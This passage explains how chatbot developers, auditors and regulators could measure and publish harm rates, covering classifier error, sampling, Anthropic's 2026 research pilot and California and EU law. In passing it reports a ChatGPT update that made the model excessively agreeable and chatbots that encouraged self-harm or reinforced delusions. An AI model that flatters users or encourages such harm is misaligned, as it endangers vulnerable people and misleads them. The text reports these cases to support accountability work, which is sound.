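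Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures because a constant bias affects both periods. This works for missed cases. If a classifier always catches 90% of the harm and never raises a false flag, a doubling of harm doubles the count. But false flags make the increase look smaller. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, doubling the true rate from 0.07% to 0.14% raises the flagged share by only 39%, from 0.163% to 0.226%. Readers therefore need the classifier's error rates even to interpret a trend.

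Safety reports also need definitions that stay the same from one report to the next. A company that improves its definition can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for one period. Suppose the old definition gave a rate of 0.15% last year and gives 0.14% this year, while the new one gives 0.20%. The apparent increase from 0.15% to 0.20% comes from the change in definition. Running both versions takes some extra computing, but it doesn't require the company to keep old conversations.

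Counts before and after a model change would help separate the model's effect from changes in what users ask. The comparison is cleaner if the company randomly assigns users to the old or new model, because both groups then send similar prompts during the same weeks. To detect a fall from 10 to 5 harmful conversations per 100,000 at three standard errors, the company would need about 540,000 conversations with each model. The report should also give the dates of changes to the model's instructions and to the classifier, because OpenAI's production data showed that misbehaviour rates can vary a lot while one model is in service.

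### A sample labelled by an outside auditor

Readers have to trust the developer's labels unless someone else checks them. Suppose 7,000 of a chatbot's 10 million conversations are harmful, and the developer uses the same classifier. The classifier flags about 16,300 conversations, of which 6,300 are harmful, and misses the other 700 harmful ones.

An auditor who read 2,000 conversations chosen at random from all the traffic would find 1.4 harmful ones on average and would have about a 25% chance of finding none. If the auditor instead read 1,600 flagged conversations and 400 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group, about 620 of the flagged ones would be harmful. The auditor could then estimate the classifier's precision at 39%, plus or minus 2.4 percentage points, and the total number of harmful conversations among those flagged at between about 5,900 and 6,700. With 200 flagged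 conversations from each of eight prompt types, the auditor could estimate precision for each type to within about seven percentage points.

The 400 unflagged conversations would almost certainly contain no harm. Even then, by the 3/n rule, up to 0.75% of all unflagged conversations could be harmful, which would be about 75,000 missed cases. The sample therefore gives a reliable minimum for the harm in all the traffic but no useful maximum.

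Classifier scores can help an auditor estimate the number of missed cases. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores contain 500 of the 700. Reading a random 400 of those conversations would turn up about 20 harmful ones, giving an estimate of 500 with a standard error of about 110. The remaining 200 cases would be spread over nearly ten million conversations, too thinly for an auditor to find by reading. They might include kinds of harm that the classifier doesn't detect, such as harm in a language it handles badly. The auditor could look for these gaps by writing test conversations and running the classifier on them.

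Reading 2,000 conversations at five minutes each would take one person about 167 hours. A second reader would be worthwhile because clinicians often disagreed about OpenAI's difficult cases. This check would reduce users' privacy more than publishing any table, because a stranger would read some of the most sensitive conversations on the service. The auditor could limit the exposure by working on the developer's premises and publishing only tallies. The auditor should control the random selection so that the developer can't choose which conversations to show. A business customer could commission the same check on its own logs if the developer told it which conversations the classifier had flagged.

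### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

Outside researchers can also study their own questions without reading any conversations. In a pilot that Anthropic believes was the first of its kind, three groups designed studies of Claude's usage and received only aggregate data. They were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

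The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, tried them on WildChat and revised them. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Its staff read every cluster description before releasing the results, and the groups then had about 60 days to analyse them and share a first draft.

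The groups could study things Anthropic hadn't planned to. Stanford's researchers found that more than half of conversations involved people handing over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR received conversations from before and after a model release, which allowed the kind of comparison a harm report needs. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed in each study, gave reasons, and published the data the researchers received.

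A harm study could use the same arrangement. The researchers would ask one multiple-choice question about the prompt type and another about whether the reply was harmful, then request a count for each combination of answers. For a rare harm, they would need far more than 250,000 conversations.

Wording mistakes were the most serious problem. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks, but the partners couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was an imperfect substitute because it contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on it gave misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had made the descriptions misleading. Other mistakes could have gone unnoticed, since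 nobody could compare the answers with the conversations. An auditor's labelled sample would make that comparison possible.

Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and hasn't decided how far it can expand the program. At the price its researchers reported for the original tool, processing 250,000 conversations would cost about $122, so staff time was probably the larger expense. The pilot also left out business and API customers, so the tutoring company would learn little about its own students.

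### What the law requires

No law in California or the EU requires developers to publish harm rates by prompt type. The table shows the rules that come closest.

| Rule | What developers provide | Recipient | Starting | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A report on each critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | No individual reports; a yearly summary goes to the legislature and governor from 2027 |
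| California's SB 243 | The yearly number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention | July 2027 | Data from each report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A report on each serious incident | EU AI Office | August 2025 | Nothing required |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Data that approved researchers request | The researchers | October 2025 | What the researchers publish |

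The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report critical safety incidents. These include harm from an event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage, and loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. A chatbot encouraging one person's suicide would probably not qualify. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

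The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) deals more directly with harmful conversations. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. By law, the report may contain only this number and the operator's protocols, so it will have no denominator.

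Suppose one company reports 50,000 referrals and another reports 20,000. If the first has 10 million users and the second has one million, the second refers users at four times the rate. Its users may be in more distress, or its software may be better at recognising distress. The count also falls when a chatbot fails to recognise someone in crisis, so a low count doesn't show that a product is safe. Operators could make the count more useful by separately publishing how many users they have.

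An earlier draft of the bill would have required more of operators, including reports on how often they detected suicidal thinking and how often a chatbot itself brought up the subject, according to a California Legislature analysis. The second number would have been much closer to a count of harmful replies. The draft also required regular independent audits. Critics argued that industry had weakened the bill, and ArcaMax reports that Common Sense Media and two other groups withdrew their support in the last days of the session.

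California returned to audits in September 2026 with a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). They must also submit to independent child-safety audits. The attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. A draft described in another California Legislature analysis would have given researchers access to aggregated audit data and required a yearly public report, but the official digest of the final law mentions neither provision.

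In the EU, reports of serious incidents lead to separate investigations, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine the reports or publish them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes monitoring models after release but doesn't specify how to analyse the data, so two companies could follow it and produce figures that can't be compared.

The Digital Services Act lets researchers request unpublished data to study systemic risks from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher could ask for a table of harm by prompt type. But the rule applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these services.

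### Calls for transparency reports and reasons for caution

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early case for regular reports in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They wanted AI companies to follow the example of social media companies, which publish figures on harmful content. For each kind of harm, a report would explain how the company defines and detects it, state how often users encountered it, and assess how well the safeguards worked. They consider the need greater for chatbots because chatbot conversations, unlike much of social media, are not public.

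They also argue that companies can measure harm cheaply by analysing a small sample, using software to find the relevant conversations and experts to judge them. The calculation for 2,000 conversations supports this only for harm that the software flags.

Without such reports, analysts have to rely on news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They counted two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Only six of the 12 database entries for 2025 described individual cases. Others covered safety tests or large groups, including one entry based on OpenAI's statement about its own users. The rise of at least 5,000-fold therefore reflects what companies and journalists published more than how chatbots behaved.

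Mengesha and colleagues propose comparing the growth of harm with the growth of exposure. If harmful conversations double while relevant conversations triple, harm per relevant conversation has fallen by a third, and they would class the problem as "mitigating". When the evidence is too uncertain to show a direction, they leave the problem unclassified. This method needs only two totals for each period, so the public could use it if developers published both. It would show whether a problem was getting worse, but not which prompts were responsible.

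Users can supply some of the missing prompts. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which people report bad experiences and an organisation looks for patterns, as American health agencies do with vaccine side effects. The paper cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI hadn't foreseen the problem, but reversed the update about a week later, after users complained online. If a user agrees to include the conversation, a report shows which prompt led to the problem. Reports can't give a harm rate, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and didn't report it. For example, someone whose delusions a chatbot has reinforced may not think there is anything to report.

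Developers have good reasons to be careful about reporting detailed failures and small groups. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have other objections, including the cost of experts, the loss of a competitive advantage, and damage to their reputation or legal position. A company that looks hard for harm will report more of it than one that barely looks, which is a reason to require the same reports from every large developer.

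Privacy doesn't explain why reports omit denominators, definitions, overall error rates or the dates of model changes, since none of these describes an individual user. Tables of harm by broad prompt type also pose little privacy risk when each cell covers many people. A developer could give business customers the same kind of table for their own traffic, so the tutoring company could see whether to work first on medication questions or on personal advice.
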